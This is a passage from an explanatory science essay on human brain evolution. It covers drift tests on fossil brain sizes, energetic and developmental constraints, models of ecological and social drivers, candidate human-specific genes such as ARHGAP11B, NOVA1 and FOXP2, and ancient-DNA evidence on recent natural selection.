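Roseman and Auerbach used an *e* of 0.009, 74,000 generations of 29 years and an effective population of 5,000. That gives a variance of 0.133 and a standard deviation of 0.365 in log units, so drift alone would typically have made brains about 44 percent larger or 31 percent smaller. They put the actual growth at 3.4 standard deviations, which drift would reach about once in 2,200 cases. In a second version of the test, where new mutations keep supplying variation, the growth is only 2.1 standard deviations from what drift predicts, and drift would reach it about once in fifty cases.

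The test makes pure drift unlikely but doesn't exclude it. If the effective population had been 1,000 instead of 5,000, the first result would drop from 3.4 to 1.5 standard deviations, which would not be unusual under drift. Researchers also study this lineage because its brains grew so much, and among hundreds of primate species a one-in-fifty event should happen several times. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* separately reached the same large brain size, which is stronger evidence against drift because drift would have been about as likely to change their brain sizes in opposite directions.

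### A moving optimum

Selection probably favoured individuals whose brains were close to the best size for the conditions of the time, and that best size changed. It is hard to believe that selection on brain size stayed weak and constant for 116,000 generations while climates, diets and neighbours changed.

Suppose that each generation the optimal brain size rises by *k* standard deviations, and selection closes a fraction *c* of the gap between the population's average and the optimum. The gap settles at *k*/*c*, and from then on the average rises as fast as the optimum. If *k* is 0.0001 and *c* is 0.01, the average stays 0.01 standard deviations behind, or about 1 cc in a brain of 1,000 cc. Doubling *c* would halve the gap, but brains would grow no faster. In this model, the speed of growth shows how quickly the optimum was changing, but not how strongly selection acted against individuals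 far from it.

The optimal brain size could also go down. Gingerich compared every pair of dates in his series to see how the difference in brain size depends on the time between them. When the time is a hundred times longer, steady growth makes the difference a hundred times larger, and a random walk makes it ten times larger. In the fossils, it is only about four times larger, as one would expect if many changes soon reversed. Part of this pattern must come from differences between individuals, because many dates have only one or two skulls. When Gingerich averaged the skulls in periods of 100,000 years, his estimate of the typical change per generation fell from 0.15 to 0.009 standard deviations. But even the lower estimate is about ninety times the long-term average, so fluctuating selection fits the evidence better than constant selection for larger brains.

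### What a large brain costs

The optimum depends on how much energy the brain uses as well as on its benefits. A human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its energy, according to *Collective action and the collaborative brain*. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) uses a maintenance requirement of 313 megajoules per kilogram of brain per year, compared with 30 for most other tissue. At that rate, a 450-gram brain needs about 90 kilocalories a day and a 1.3-kilogram brain about 265.

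Brains can grow much faster over generations if the disadvantage of a larger brain shrinks slightly. Suppose a brain 1 percent larger increases its owner's offspring by 1.000 percent through better foraging, but reduces them by 0.999 percent because it needs more food. The net advantage is 0.001 percent, about the long-term average for hominins. If food becomes slightly easier to get and the reduction falls to 0.989 percent, the net advantage rises to 0.011 percent. Brains would then grow eleven times as fast, although intelligence was no more useful than before.

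Meat and cooking may have made larger brains easier to fuel. Stone tools made meat easier to obtain, and cooking softens food and lets the body extract more energy from it. The primatologist Richard Wrangham has argued that cooking began with early *Homo erectus*, during the first fast spell of brain growth. But most evidence of controlled fire is much later. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) places its origin or consolidation in the Middle Pleistocene, roughly 780,000 to 130,000 years ago, so cooking is more likely to have contributed to the second fast spell than to the first.

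The body could also have saved energy elsewhere. Under the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995, a richer diet allowed hominins to have smaller guts, which freed energy for larger brains. Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler tested this in 2011 on 100 mammal species. After adjusting for fat-free body weight, they found that species with larger brains did not have smaller guts. This counts against the hypothesis as a general rule for mammals, though humans could still be an exception. They did find a trade-off between brain size and body fat. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* describes brains and fat as alternative safeguards against starvation, because an animal can live off its reserves or think of another way to find food.

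Childbirth also limits brain size, since a baby's head has to pass through the mother's pelvis. Humans avoid part of the problem by growing much of the brain after birth. Chimpanzee brains reach adult size between ages 2 and 5, and human brains at 5 to 7 by older estimates or about 12 by recent scans. This slow growth requires a long childhood in which others must feed the child, so a species whose adults share food and childcare could support larger brains than one whose mothers raise their young alone.

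### Ecological and social drivers

Having enough energy makes a larger brain possible but doesn't explain how it was useful. Biologists have proposed ecological benefits, such as finding food in a changeable climate, and social ones, such as keeping track of allies and rivals. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* argues that many of these proposals need not compete because they are parts of one chain. It sets out a model by Dunbar and Shultz in which danger from predators favours larger groups, and living in larger groups requires more cognition, which requires a larger neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. In this model, an adequate food supply is a condition for evolving a larger brain.

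Comparisons of living species have not settled the matter. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* calls the support for ecological drivers relatively weak. But Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that primate brain size was consistently linked to diet, and found some evidence for a link to sociality. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, found effects of both. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out that such correlations cannot show which came first. Species that evolved large brains for another reason might then be able to live in larger groups or harsher places.

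González-Forero and Andy Gardner therefore built a model of the process itself in 2018. Each simulated female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. The brain uses its share to learn and remember skills, which bring in more energy. She faces four kinds of problem: finding food alone, finding it with a partner, outwitting another individual, and working with a partner to outwit another pair. González-Forero and Gardner varied the proportions of these problems and looked for the mix that produced brains and bodies of the observed size.

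The mix that best fit *Homo sapiens* was 60 percent solitary problems, 30 percent cooperation and 10 percent competition between groups. Cooperation made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on their partner's skills instead of using energy to grow a larger brain of their own. Competition between individuals started arms races, but these took too much energy for human-sized brains to last. Large brains also evolved only if adults could keep learning useful things for a long time. González-Forero suggests that accumulated culture could make this possible, though the model does not include culture.

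The percentages are less reliable than their precision suggests. Only 12 of the model's 26 parameters come entirely from measurements. The parameters for the mix of problems were chosen because they gave the right adult brain and body sizes, so matching those sizes doesn't independently test the model. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles ran a better test by checking how brain size changes over time, and the results were mixed. The simulated *Homo sapiens* follows the fossils fairly well. But the simulated *Homo heidelbergensis* reaches its final brain size within about 1.1 million years of a *Homo habilis*-like start, much sooner than in the fossil record, and the simulated *Homo habilis* brain swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams.

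### When selection acts on another trait

All of this assumes that selection acted on brain size itself. Grabowski (2016), in *Bigger Brains Led to Bigger Bodies?*, used a version of the breeder's equation for several traits, also due to Lande, to separate selection on brains from selection on bodies. For two traits it is

change in brain = *A* × *s*(brain) + *C* × *s*(body),

change in body = *C* × *s*(brain) + *B* × *s*(body).

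Here *s* is the strength of selection on each trait while the other stays the same, *A* and *B* are the genetic variances of brain and body size, and *C* is their covariance, which measures how much the same genes affect both. Even if a larger body brings no advantage, so that *s*(body) is zero, selection for larger brains will also make bodies larger, by *C*/*A* times the increase in brain size.

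Between *Australopithecus afarensis* and early *Homo erectus*, average brain weight rose by 68 percent and body weight by 30 percent. In log units, the increases are 0.52 and 0.27, so selection on brain size alone could account for all the growth in body size if the genetic covariance between the two traits were half as large as the brain's genetic variance. Grabowski estimated the variances and covariances from living people and chimpanzees and used them to calculate the strength of selection. In this transition, selection favoured larger brains but not larger bodies.

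For the later step from early *Homo erectus* to *Homo heidelbergensis*, Grabowski's result depends on the data used. Using the variation observed among living people, he found selection for both larger brains and larger bodies. Using genetic variation estimated from twins, he found selection for larger brains and smaller bodies, because selection for larger brains alone would have made bodies bigger than they became. Both calculations assume that the covariances between brain and body size stayed roughly constant for millions of years. If Grabowski is right about the first transition, studies of relative brain size understate the effect of selection on brains, because they subtract the growth in body size that this selection caused.

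Smaller bodies could also have contributed to the recent decrease in brain size, but they would explain only part of it. Hawks (2011), in *Selection for smaller brains in Holocene human evolution*, therefore argues that selection favored smaller brains.

González-Forero reached a very different conclusion from Grabowski's by adding evolution over time to the 2018 model. Survival in the model is constant, and fertility depends only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs, so selection acts directly only on follicles. Brains still evolve to human size because mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles later in life. When González-Forero removes the genetic link between brain and follicles, brain size does not evolve.

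González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the human brain in this model a by-product of selection for fertility, which makes its evolution sound more accidental than it is. The brain and the follicles are linked because a larger brain learns more skills, and skills bring in the energy that follicles need. Most people would describe this as a brain that evolved because it was useful. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that the model has no direct selection on the brain because of how it defines survival and fertility.

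More importantly, González-Forero got from an australopith brain to a human one by making the problems of finding food more solitary and the benefits of learning longer-lasting. These changes altered how individuals developed, and so the link between brain and follicles, but not which traits selection favoured. This could not show up in Grabowski's equations because they contain only brain and body size, so selection on a third trait that shares genes with the brain would appear as selection on the brain.

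### Feedback without a threshold

Suppose that larger brains make better tools, better tools bring in more food, and more food lowers the cost of a still larger brain. Let *V* be brain volume as a multiple of 450 cc, and let the proportional growth rate rise in step with it:

(1/*V*) × d*V*/d*t* = 0.2 × *V* per million years.

The solution is *V* = 1/(1 − 0.2*t*). Starting from 450 cc, brains reach 563 cc after one million years, 750 cc after two and 1,125 cc after three. Growth accelerates even in percentage terms, from 25 percent in the first million years to 33 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third. Brains triple to 1,350 cc in 3.3 million years. The same rule applies at every volume along the way, so the model has no threshold.

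Püschel and colleagues think their accelerating slopes fit this kind of feedback between brain size and social life, culture, technology or language. Language could drive such a loop without any tools if better speakers made conversation more demanding for everyone else. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues modelled a related loop in which culture drives the growth of brains and groups. Ordinary feedback would also produce an accelerating curve, so such a curve is no evidence for a threshold.

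But feedback alone does not explain the whole record. In the equation above, brains become infinitely large after five million years, so the growing disadvantages of larger brains would have to slow the growth. This may have happened in *Homo sapiens*, whose brains show little or no growth over the last 300,000 years in most studies. The long plateau before 2 million years ago and Gingerich's later standstill are harder to explain, because a simple feedback loop would keep speeding up. Something other than brain size, perhaps diet, must also have started the growth in *Homo* but not in *Paranthropus*, whose brains were initially about as large.

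To test the loop, researchers would need a record of technology as detailed as the one for skulls. *Through Time and Across Traits* compares brain volume with how far hominins carried stone and with the size of their stone tools. Brain volume has the most detailed record of the three, and it is the only one with published tests that separate steady change from standstill or random fluctuation. Until similar tests exist for tools, it will be hard to say whether technology improved before the periods of fast brain growth, as a loop that starts with diet would require, or after them.

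## Did one or a few genetic changes make the human mind?

Fossil skulls show how fast brains grew, but not how many mutations caused the growth. The simplest cause of a threshold would be one or a few mutations that gave their carriers a new kind of mind. The archaeologist Richard Klein has proposed that such a mutation happened about 50,000 years ago. In principle, geneticists should be able to find it, because every living person would have it and no ape would.

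### How geneticists find human-specific changes

Geneticists line up human DNA with that of chimpanzees, gorillas and other mammals. If humans differ at a position where the other species match, the change probably happened after the split from chimpanzees. There are tens of millions of such differences, most with little or no effect. *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain*, by Song, Greenberg and colleagues, reports that the protein-coding parts of the genome are 99 percent identical in humans and chimpanzees. Studies of other vertebrates suggest that more than 80 percent of useful changes lie outside those parts, in regulatory DNA, which controls when and where genes are active.

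Older ape genomes had gaps in long repetitive stretches, where recently duplicated genes tend to lie. In 2025, *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* filled most of the gaps by reading 215 chromosomes from end to end. Between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of an ape genome could not be matched one to one with another ape's, partly because repetitive DNA is hard to line up. The complete genomes revealed 3,268 regions where human DNA had changed unusually fast, more than twice as many as the older genomes had revealed.

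Ancient DNA helps to date the changes. The ancestors of *Homo sapiens* split from those of Neanderthals and Denisovans, a related group from Asia, about 600,000 years ago, though estimates range from 300,000 to 1 million years. If Neanderthals had the human version of a gene, it probably arose before that split, and if only *Homo sapiens* has it, it probably arose later. Neanderthal brains were as large as those of *Homo sapiens*, so the shared changes may explain brain size, but they cannot explain any inborn mental difference between the two species.

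Few protein changes are found in all *Homo sapiens* and no Neanderthals, and the list shrinks as geneticists sequence more people. *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* (Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues, 2025) checked 37 changes from an earlier list in 455,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British health database, and found people who still had the ancient version at 17 of the 37 positions. *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* (Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues, 2025) drew up a new list from a much more diverse group of only 237 people, who all shared changes in 79 genes. The clearest pattern among those genes was a link to the kidneys, perhaps because the changes helped people to retain water.

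### Candidates older than the Neanderthal split

Human accelerated regions are stretches of DNA that stayed nearly the same in other mammals but changed quickly in humans. Early searches found 3,171 of them. Newer searches found 312 or 1,674, depending on which species they compared and how they defined acceleration. Many of the regions lie near genes for brain development and regulate genes in nerve cells. Comparison with apes dates the changes only to the last six million years or so.

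The best-tested of these regions is HARE5. Researchers put the human sequence into mice and swapped the human and chimpanzee versions in lab-grown cells. The human version changed the activity of a neighbouring gene, *FZD8*, and increased the capacity of neural progenitors, the dividing cells that produce neurons. According to Song and colleagues, HARE5 is one of only a handful of human-specific regulatory changes definitively linked to a trait. In another experiment, researchers deleted 409 accelerated regions one at a time from neural stem cells, and only 15 of the deletions affected how the cells multiplied. The other regions may affect something the experiment did not measure, or may have backups that take over when they are deleted.

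Duplicated genes have given more dramatic results. An extra copy can change freely while the other keeps its original function. *ARHGAP11B* arose about 5 million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene. *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis* explains that a later mutation of a single DNA letter gave the ARHGAP11B protein a new ending. Neanderthals and Denisovans also had the gene.

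*Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* describes experiments in which mouse embryos given the gene *ARHGAP11B* produced more basal progenitors, cells that generate much of the neocortex. In half the cases, the normally smooth mouse cortex folded. Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) found in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* that ferrets given the gene produced neurons for longer and had more of them in the upper layers of the cortex. The mouse and ferret experiments forced the gene to be active for a short time. A later experiment in marmosets, small monkeys, used the gene's human control sequence, so its activity was closer to natural. The marmoset fetuses developed a larger, folded cortex.

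*Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* tested ARHGAP11B in organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Adding the gene to chimpanzee organoids doubled the number of basal progenitors, and blocking it in human organoids reduced them to the chimpanzee level. This is good evidence that the gene contributes to the size of the human cortex. But if the gene is 5 million years old, hominins had it for about 3 million years while their brains hardly grew. Either the mutation that gave the gene its effect happened long after the duplication that created it, or the gene could do little until other changes, or a better food supply, made a larger brain possible.

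Two other duplicated genes arose at different times. Megan Dennis and colleagues estimated in 2012 that *SRGAP2C* appeared about 2.4 million years ago, close to the start of the first period of rapid brain growth. In mice, it gives neurons more spines, the small outgrowths that receive signals, and makes them mature more slowly, as human neurons do. Ian Fiddes and colleagues estimated that working *NOTCH2NL* genes appeared 3 to 4 million years ago. In 2018 they reported that adding *NOTCH2NL* to mouse organoids made progenitors turn into neurons later, while removing it from human organoids made them do so earlier. A delay gives progenitors more time to multiply, which can produce more neurons. The three genes affect different steps of development, and their estimated dates span more than 2 million years.

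### Candidates found only in *Homo sapiens*

In 2022, Pinson and colleagues reported that a change in the gene *TKTL1* might explain why *Homo sapiens* had more neurons in the frontal lobe than Neanderthals. The two versions of the protein differ in one amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins. In animals, fetal brain tissue and organoids, the modern human version led to more basal progenitors and more neurons than the Neanderthal one.

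Evidence from living people with the Neanderthal version weakened the claim. Molz and colleagues found 62 of them in UK Biobank. Five unrelated carriers had brain scans, and most measurements of their frontal lobes fell in the middle half of the range for people with the modern version. Male carriers have no modern copy to make up for the Neanderthal one, because the gene is on the X chromosome and men have only one. Four of the nine male carriers whose education the team compared had a university degree. Samples this small could reveal only a very large effect, but the laboratory results had suggested one that large.

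The evidence from southern Africa is more damaging. Jakobsson and colleagues report that the old version makes up 32 percent of copies in the Khoe-San, the region's indigenous peoples. At that frequency, about a third of Khoe-San men have only the old version. Jakobsson and colleagues call the *TKTL1* change a false positive, which looked universal because geneticists had sequenced too few people from some populations.

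*NOVA1* is a stronger candidate because almost everyone has its modern version. *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* (Tajima, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) found that version in all but six of 650,058 human sequences. The gene's protein helps edit the RNA messages of nerve cells, and the modern version differs from the older one by one amino acid. Mice given the human change had brains of normal size, and their protein bound RNA as strongly as before. But it edited some messages differently, and the mice made different calls as pups and as adults.

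The mouse calls are very different from language, and Molz and colleagues point out that any link to speech will remain speculative until someone tests the speech of people with the old version. Organoid experiments have given conflicting results. In some, restoring the old version changed the shape and electrical activity of the tissue, but in another, which used different stem cells, it did not. Some evidence suggests that natural selection spread the modern version, but Tajima and colleagues call one of their tests only suggestive, because they ran several and it barely passed the usual standard. They infer that the change became common before human populations separated, because all populations have it.

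Regulatory changes are harder to assess. *Modern human changes in regulatory regions implicated in cortical development* (Moriano and Boeckx, 2020) identified 212 genes whose regulatory DNA differs between *Homo sapiens* and its extinct relatives. Any of these changes could matter, and researchers have tested few of them the way they tested *NOVA1*.

### FOXP2

People with a damaged copy of the gene *FOXP2* have severe speech problems, and the human version of its protein differs from the chimpanzee's at two amino acids. In 2002, Wolfgang Enard and colleagues proposed that the human version had spread within the last 200,000 years in a selective sweep, in which a useful mutation spreads quickly and carries neighboring DNA with it. The gene soon became known as a possible key to language.

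Ancient DNA then showed that Neanderthals and Denisovans had both changes. Tajima and colleagues add that later analyses of more diverse human genomes found no sign of recent selection on these changes. *FOXP2*, a review of the gene, reports that one of the two changes also arose independently in some carnivores and bats, so that change alone cannot be enough for language.

The gene still matters for speech. Mice with the two human changes differ from ordinary mice in learning and in the connections between some of their neurons. Their calls changed noticeably in one study and hardly at all in another. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* describes a regulatory variant of *FOXP2* that nearly all living people have and Neanderthals lacked. The paper suggests that language developed through many changes in several genes, each with a subtle effect.

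### ASPM and Microcephalin

In 2005, the geneticist Bruce Lahn's group reported that new variants of two brain genes, *Microcephalin* and *ASPM*, had recently spread through natural selection. Damage to either gene can cause microcephaly, in which the brain is far smaller than normal. *No evidence that polymorphisms of brain regulator genes Microcephalin and ASPM* gives estimated ages of 37,000 years (range 14,000 to 60,000) for the *Microcephalin* variant and 5,800 years (range 500 to 14,000) for the *ASPM* variant. The central estimates are close to the dates of the spread of symbolic behaviour in Europe and the rise of cities in the Near East, respectively. The theory was that both variants might increase brain size and intelligence.

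But people with the new variants turned out not to have larger heads or higher mental ability. *Autosomal recessive primary microcephaly (MCPH)* notes that population growth and geographic spread could have produced the same pattern of variants without selection. The *Microcephalin* variant was also less common in Africa than in Europe and Asia, which drew the work into a dispute about race and intelligence. Richardson's *Race and IQ in the postgenomic age* examines that dispute in detail.

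The original reasoning also had a gap. Microcephaly shows that the brain needs a working copy of these genes to grow normally, but not that a different working version would make it grow larger. *Accelerated Evolution of the ASPM Gene Controlling Brain Size* had already found that *ASPM* began to evolve faster in African apes several million years before hominin brains expanded. The gene changed especially fast in both gorillas and humans, yet gorilla brains never reached human size.

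Even without these problems, neither variant could have made the human mind. About 70 percent of copies of the *Microcephalin* gene worldwide are the new variant, so at least 9 percent of people (0.3 × 0.3) don't carry it, and they speak and reason like everyone else.

### What the oldest population splits rule out

The same argument applies to a mutation that nobody has identified yet. Children of any ancestry can learn any human language. If one mutation made language possible, it must either have arisen before living populations separated or have spread to all of them afterwards.

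Jakobsson and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 28 people who lived in southern Africa between 10,200 and 150 years ago. These people's ancestors had separated from those of all other known populations about 300,000 years ago. The date depends on the assumed mutation rate, but it is many times older than Klein's 50,000 years. The team also found no sign that this population received DNA from elsewhere until about 1,400 years ago.

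The least mixed Khoe-San today get, on average, about 79 percent of their DNA from the ancient southern Africans. If a mutation for language had arisen elsewhere 50,000 years ago and reached southern Africa only with those late migrants, about 62 percent of these Khoe-San (0.79 × 0.79) would have no copy, unless selection had since spread it very quickly. Yet all Khoe-San peoples have full language. Southern Africa also has some of the earliest archaeological evidence of modern behaviour, from at least 100,000 years ago.

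A few earlier migrants, too few to detect, could have brought a useful mutation with them. It would then have needed time to spread. In a well-mixed population of *N* breeding individuals, a mutation whose carriers have an advantage *s* takes roughly

*T* = 2 × ln(2*N*) / *s* generations

to go from a single copy to nearly everyone. With *N* = 10,000 and a 1 percent advantage, that is about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years. A 10 percent advantage would shorten it to about 5,000 years, but the mutation would still have had to cross between populations that had almost no contact. It could have travelled more easily in the other direction, since southern Africans seem to have moved north at times, possibly from about 70,000 years ago. A late mutation that began in the south and then reached everyone else is therefore unlikely but not impossible.

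The test is not evidence against an earlier mutation. One that arose between 600,000 and 300,000 years ago could be present in all living people but missing from Neanderthals, as the *NOVA1* change may be.

### Dating the variants linked to intelligence

Libedinsky, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of genetic variants linked to brain and cognitive traits*, collected 33,621 genetic variants that earlier studies had linked to human traits, from eye shape to intelligence. They looked up each variant's age in a database of estimates based on how much the DNA around a variant has mutated and been reshuffled. The ages formed two peaks, at about 1.1 million years ago and about 55,000 years ago.

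Variants linked to the brain and cognition were younger than expected. The median age was about 500,000 years for variants linked to fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), 475,000 for psychiatric disorders and just under 300,000 for the area and thickness of the cortex. Libedinsky's team noted that the recent peak coincides with the migration out of Africa and the start of the Upper Palaeolithic.

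The anthropologist John Hawks had already criticised an earlier draft of the study. In *Did two pulses of evolution supercharge human cognition?*, he argues that a recent peak would appear even if none of the variants affected any trait. New mutations arise in every generation and most soon disappear, so most of the variants that exist at any time are young. The recent peak is higher among all variants than among those linked to traits, because studies of traits tend to miss rare variants, which are mostly young.

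A standard result for mutations with no effect on survival shows how closely age depends on frequency. If a fraction *x* of copies carry the mutation, its expected age is

4*N* × *x*/(1 − *x*) × ln(1/*x*) generations.

With an effective population size of 10,000 and generations of 25 years, a mutation at a frequency of 1 percent is on average about 47,000 years old, and one at 40 percent is about 610,000 years old. A mixture of rare and common variants will therefore contain many from both periods, even if there was no burst of evolution. In Libedinsky's data, the rarer variants mostly date from the last 300,000 years, and the most common ones are mostly older.

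The published study partly answers this objection. It compares the variants with random ones of similar frequency and still finds more from the last 60,000 years than expected. But matching for frequency doesn't account for natural selection against harmful variants, which Hawks also raises. Harmful variants tend to be younger than harmless ones of the same frequency, because selection has removed most of the old ones. If genes for the brain are especially sensitive to damage, variants in them will tend to be young even if the brain has not evolved any faster recently. Libedinsky and colleagues themselves found younger variants in the genes that tolerate damage least.

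More fundamentally, the method can date only variants that some living people have and others lack. Everyone would have a mutation that made the human mind, so studies that compare people could never find it. In addition, about 90 percent of the available data comes from Europeans. Even if the results are accurate, they do not support the idea that a late mutation made the human mind, because the typical variant linked to intelligence is older than *Homo sapiens*.

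### One switch or many changes

The evidence fits many genetic changes spread over millions of years much better than a single decisive one. The best-supported candidates arose at different times and variously affect how long progenitor cells multiply, how slowly neurons mature, or how cells edit their RNA. None of them has given an animal anything like human reasoning. Jakobsson and colleagues propose that many different combinations of variants can produce a fully modern human, which would explain why some healthy people repeatedly prove to lack changes that were thought essential.

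Geneticists have tested few regulatory mutations, so they could have missed one with a large effect. Some mutations may also have an effect only in combination, and most experiments test one at a time. The case against a single decisive mutation is therefore strong for the last 50,000 years and weaker for the period before 300,000 years ago.

A long series of small genetic changes could also have produced a threshold effect. If language, for example, needed slow-maturing neurons, a large cortex and fine control of the voice, the mutation that completed the last of these would have had a far greater effect than the same mutation a million years earlier. It would look ordinary in the genome, because its importance would have come from the changes already in place.

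## Has natural selection sped up in the last 40,000 years, and did it act on intelligence?

Selection can change a trait by making thousands of existing variants slightly more or less common, so human evolution could continue without a late mutation for the mind. Some researchers think selection of all kinds has been much faster in the last 40,000 years than before. If it also favoured intelligence, human mental ability might have risen more quickly around the time of the first cave paintings, or of the first farms and cities.

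### The 2007 claim

In 2007, John Hawks and four colleagues searched the DNA of living people of European, African and East Asian ancestry for mutations that had spread unusually fast. A new mutation appears on a single chromosome, surrounded by that chromosome's particular sequence of variants. Paired chromosomes swap segments when the body makes eggs and sperm, so the stretch of original sequence around the mutation gets shorter over the generations. If a mutation is common but the stretch around it is still long, the mutation must have spread quickly. That rarely happens by chance, so natural selection is the most likely cause.

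The length of the stretch also gives a rough age. If the chance of a swap somewhere within it is *r* per generation, the share of copies still intact after *t* generations is about e^(−*rt*), and therefore

*t* = ln(1/share intact) / *r*.

For a stretch of 100,000 DNA letters, *r* is about 0.001. If 45 percent of copies are intact, the mutation is about 800 generations, or 20,000 years, old.

The team found hundreds of such mutations from the last 40,000 years and estimated that selection had affected roughly one gene in seven. As Hawks explains in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, they reasoned that this pace must be new. If selection had been so common for 100,000 years, hundreds of earlier mutations would by now have spread to everyone, and each would have left a wide region of DNA in which people hardly differ. Such regions are very rare, so the team concluded that adaptive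 change had recently been ten to a hundred times as fast as over most of human evolution.

They gave two causes. Farming and the move into new climates created new problems for selection to act on, and population growth supplied more mutations. Suppose that *N* people breed, and that each of their 2*N* copies of the genome has a chance *u* of a useful new mutation. If the mutation gives its carriers a small advantage *s*, it has a chance of about 2*s* of surviving its first generations, when most new mutations disappear by bad luck. The number of successful new mutations per generation is then

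2*N* × *u* × 2*s* = 4*Nus*,

so a population a hundred times larger produces a hundred times as many. The team also found somewhat earlier strong selection in Africa, which they attributed to earlier population growth there.

The method is biased towards recent selection. After 200,000 years, only about one copy in 3,000 of a 100,000-letter stretch would still be intact, so long stretches would be mostly recent even if selection had always worked at the same rate. The case for a speed-up therefore depends on the missing older regions rather than on the number of young mutations. Hawks concedes that the team knew too little about how migration and mixture affect the length of the stretches, which could have inflated their estimate, but they also could not detect selection on old variants, which would have lowered it. He was not sure at the time that the estimate was right to within a factor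 of ten.

### Watching selection in ancient DNA

DNA from ancient skeletons lets geneticists directly observe changes in how common a genetic variant is. But in Europe, most of these changes came from migration. About 4,500 years ago, for example, herders from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas moved west and contributed 40 to 80 percent of the ancestry in much of Europe. Their arrival changed the frequency of almost every variant, whether it was useful or not.

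Akbari, Perry and colleagues, in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, published in April 2026, found a way to separate selection from migration. They analysed 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years, 10,016 of them with new data, together with 6,438 living people. For each of 9.7 million variants they fitted the equation

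ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *s* × *t* + *g*.

Here *p* is the variant's frequency in the population where a person lived, *t* is the date in units of two generations (58 years), and *g* is the part of the frequency predicted by the person's genetic similarity to everyone else in the data. The selection coefficient *s* is roughly the reproductive advantage of people with two copies of the variant over people with none. If a variant kept becoming more common in Britain, Hungary and Italy during centuries when few migrants arrived, *s* will be positive. If it became more common only because the steppe herders brought it, *g* will account for the rise.

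The usual cutoff for significance would have let in too many false signals, so Akbari and colleagues used a stricter one based on medical data from living people. Variants with stronger evidence of selection were more likely to affect some measured trait, until the proportion that did leveled off at about five times the average. They set the cutoff at the point where it leveled off. This pattern did not appear in simulations without directional selection.

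They found 479 places in the genome with an estimated probability of selection above 99 percent. The median strength of selection was 0.86 percent, excluding a region of immune genes that they counted separately. At that strength, a variant with a starting frequency of 10 percent would reach about 33 percent in 10,000 years. A further calculation suggests at least 3,800 cases of selection, most of them too weak to identify individually. Earlier studies had reported 38 places outside the immune region, and only 18 of those passed the new test.

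Many of the clearest cases concern disease. The frequency of a variant that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost zero to about 9 percent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to 3 percent, perhaps because tuberculosis had become common. Maravall-López, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system*, combined the same selection results with medical data and concluded that selection had made the immune system more active overall.

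Other geneticists had estimated that directional selection contributed little to recent changes in the genome. Akbari and colleagues agree that it explains only about 2 percent of the changes in variant frequency, but there were so many changes that 2 percent still amounts to thousands. They also considered whether selection against harmful mutations could have altered the frequency of neighbouring variants and produced false trends. Such trends last only 10 to 20 generations, whereas the ones they found last for hundreds.

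Selection also acted outside the West. In *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia* (2026), Barton, Rohland and colleagues applied the same method to 1,862 ancient people from East Eurasia and found 40 signals of selection. Fewer signals were expected because the sample was about an eighth the size of the western one. The trends in East and West were highly correlated, both for single variants and for complex traits, although most of the skin lightening in East Asia happened before farming. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (2026), a separate team, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, tested 7,244 ancient and living people from five regions, including Africa and the Americas. They found 31 signals, and much of the selection was shared between regions.

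### Is it really a speed-up?

Hawks says the new study confirms his model, and points out that its 3,800 cases would correspond to about one protein-coding gene in six, close to his team's one in seven. But the two figures measure different things, because the 2007 estimate covers new mutations over 40,000 years in three regions of the world, while the 2026 estimate covers mostly older variants over 10,000 years in one region. At most a third of the 479 cases look like new mutations that selection has favoured ever since they arose.

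The argument for a speed-up is much the same in both studies. If variants had been rising this fast for 40,000 or 50,000 years, many would have reached 100 percent in Europe and zero in East Asia, or the reverse, but hardly any have. Akbari and colleagues offer two explanations, and only the first involves a speed-up. Selection may have become stronger in the last 10,000 years, or it may always have been strong but have kept changing direction, as with the tuberculosis variant, so that few variants spread to everyone. Brain size seems to have fluctuated in this way for millions of years. The second explanation also weakens the 2007 argument, because selection that reverses leaves few of the regions that Hawks's team looked for.

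There is direct evidence that selection on variants for immunity and metabolism was stronger in the Bronze Age, which began about 5,000 years ago, than among the first farmers and the hunter-gatherers before them. People in the Bronze Age lived in denser settlements and closer to their animals, and were more exposed to one another's diseases. The evidence for a speed-up is good for these traits over the last 5,000 years, but indirect for the 40,000 years of the original claim.

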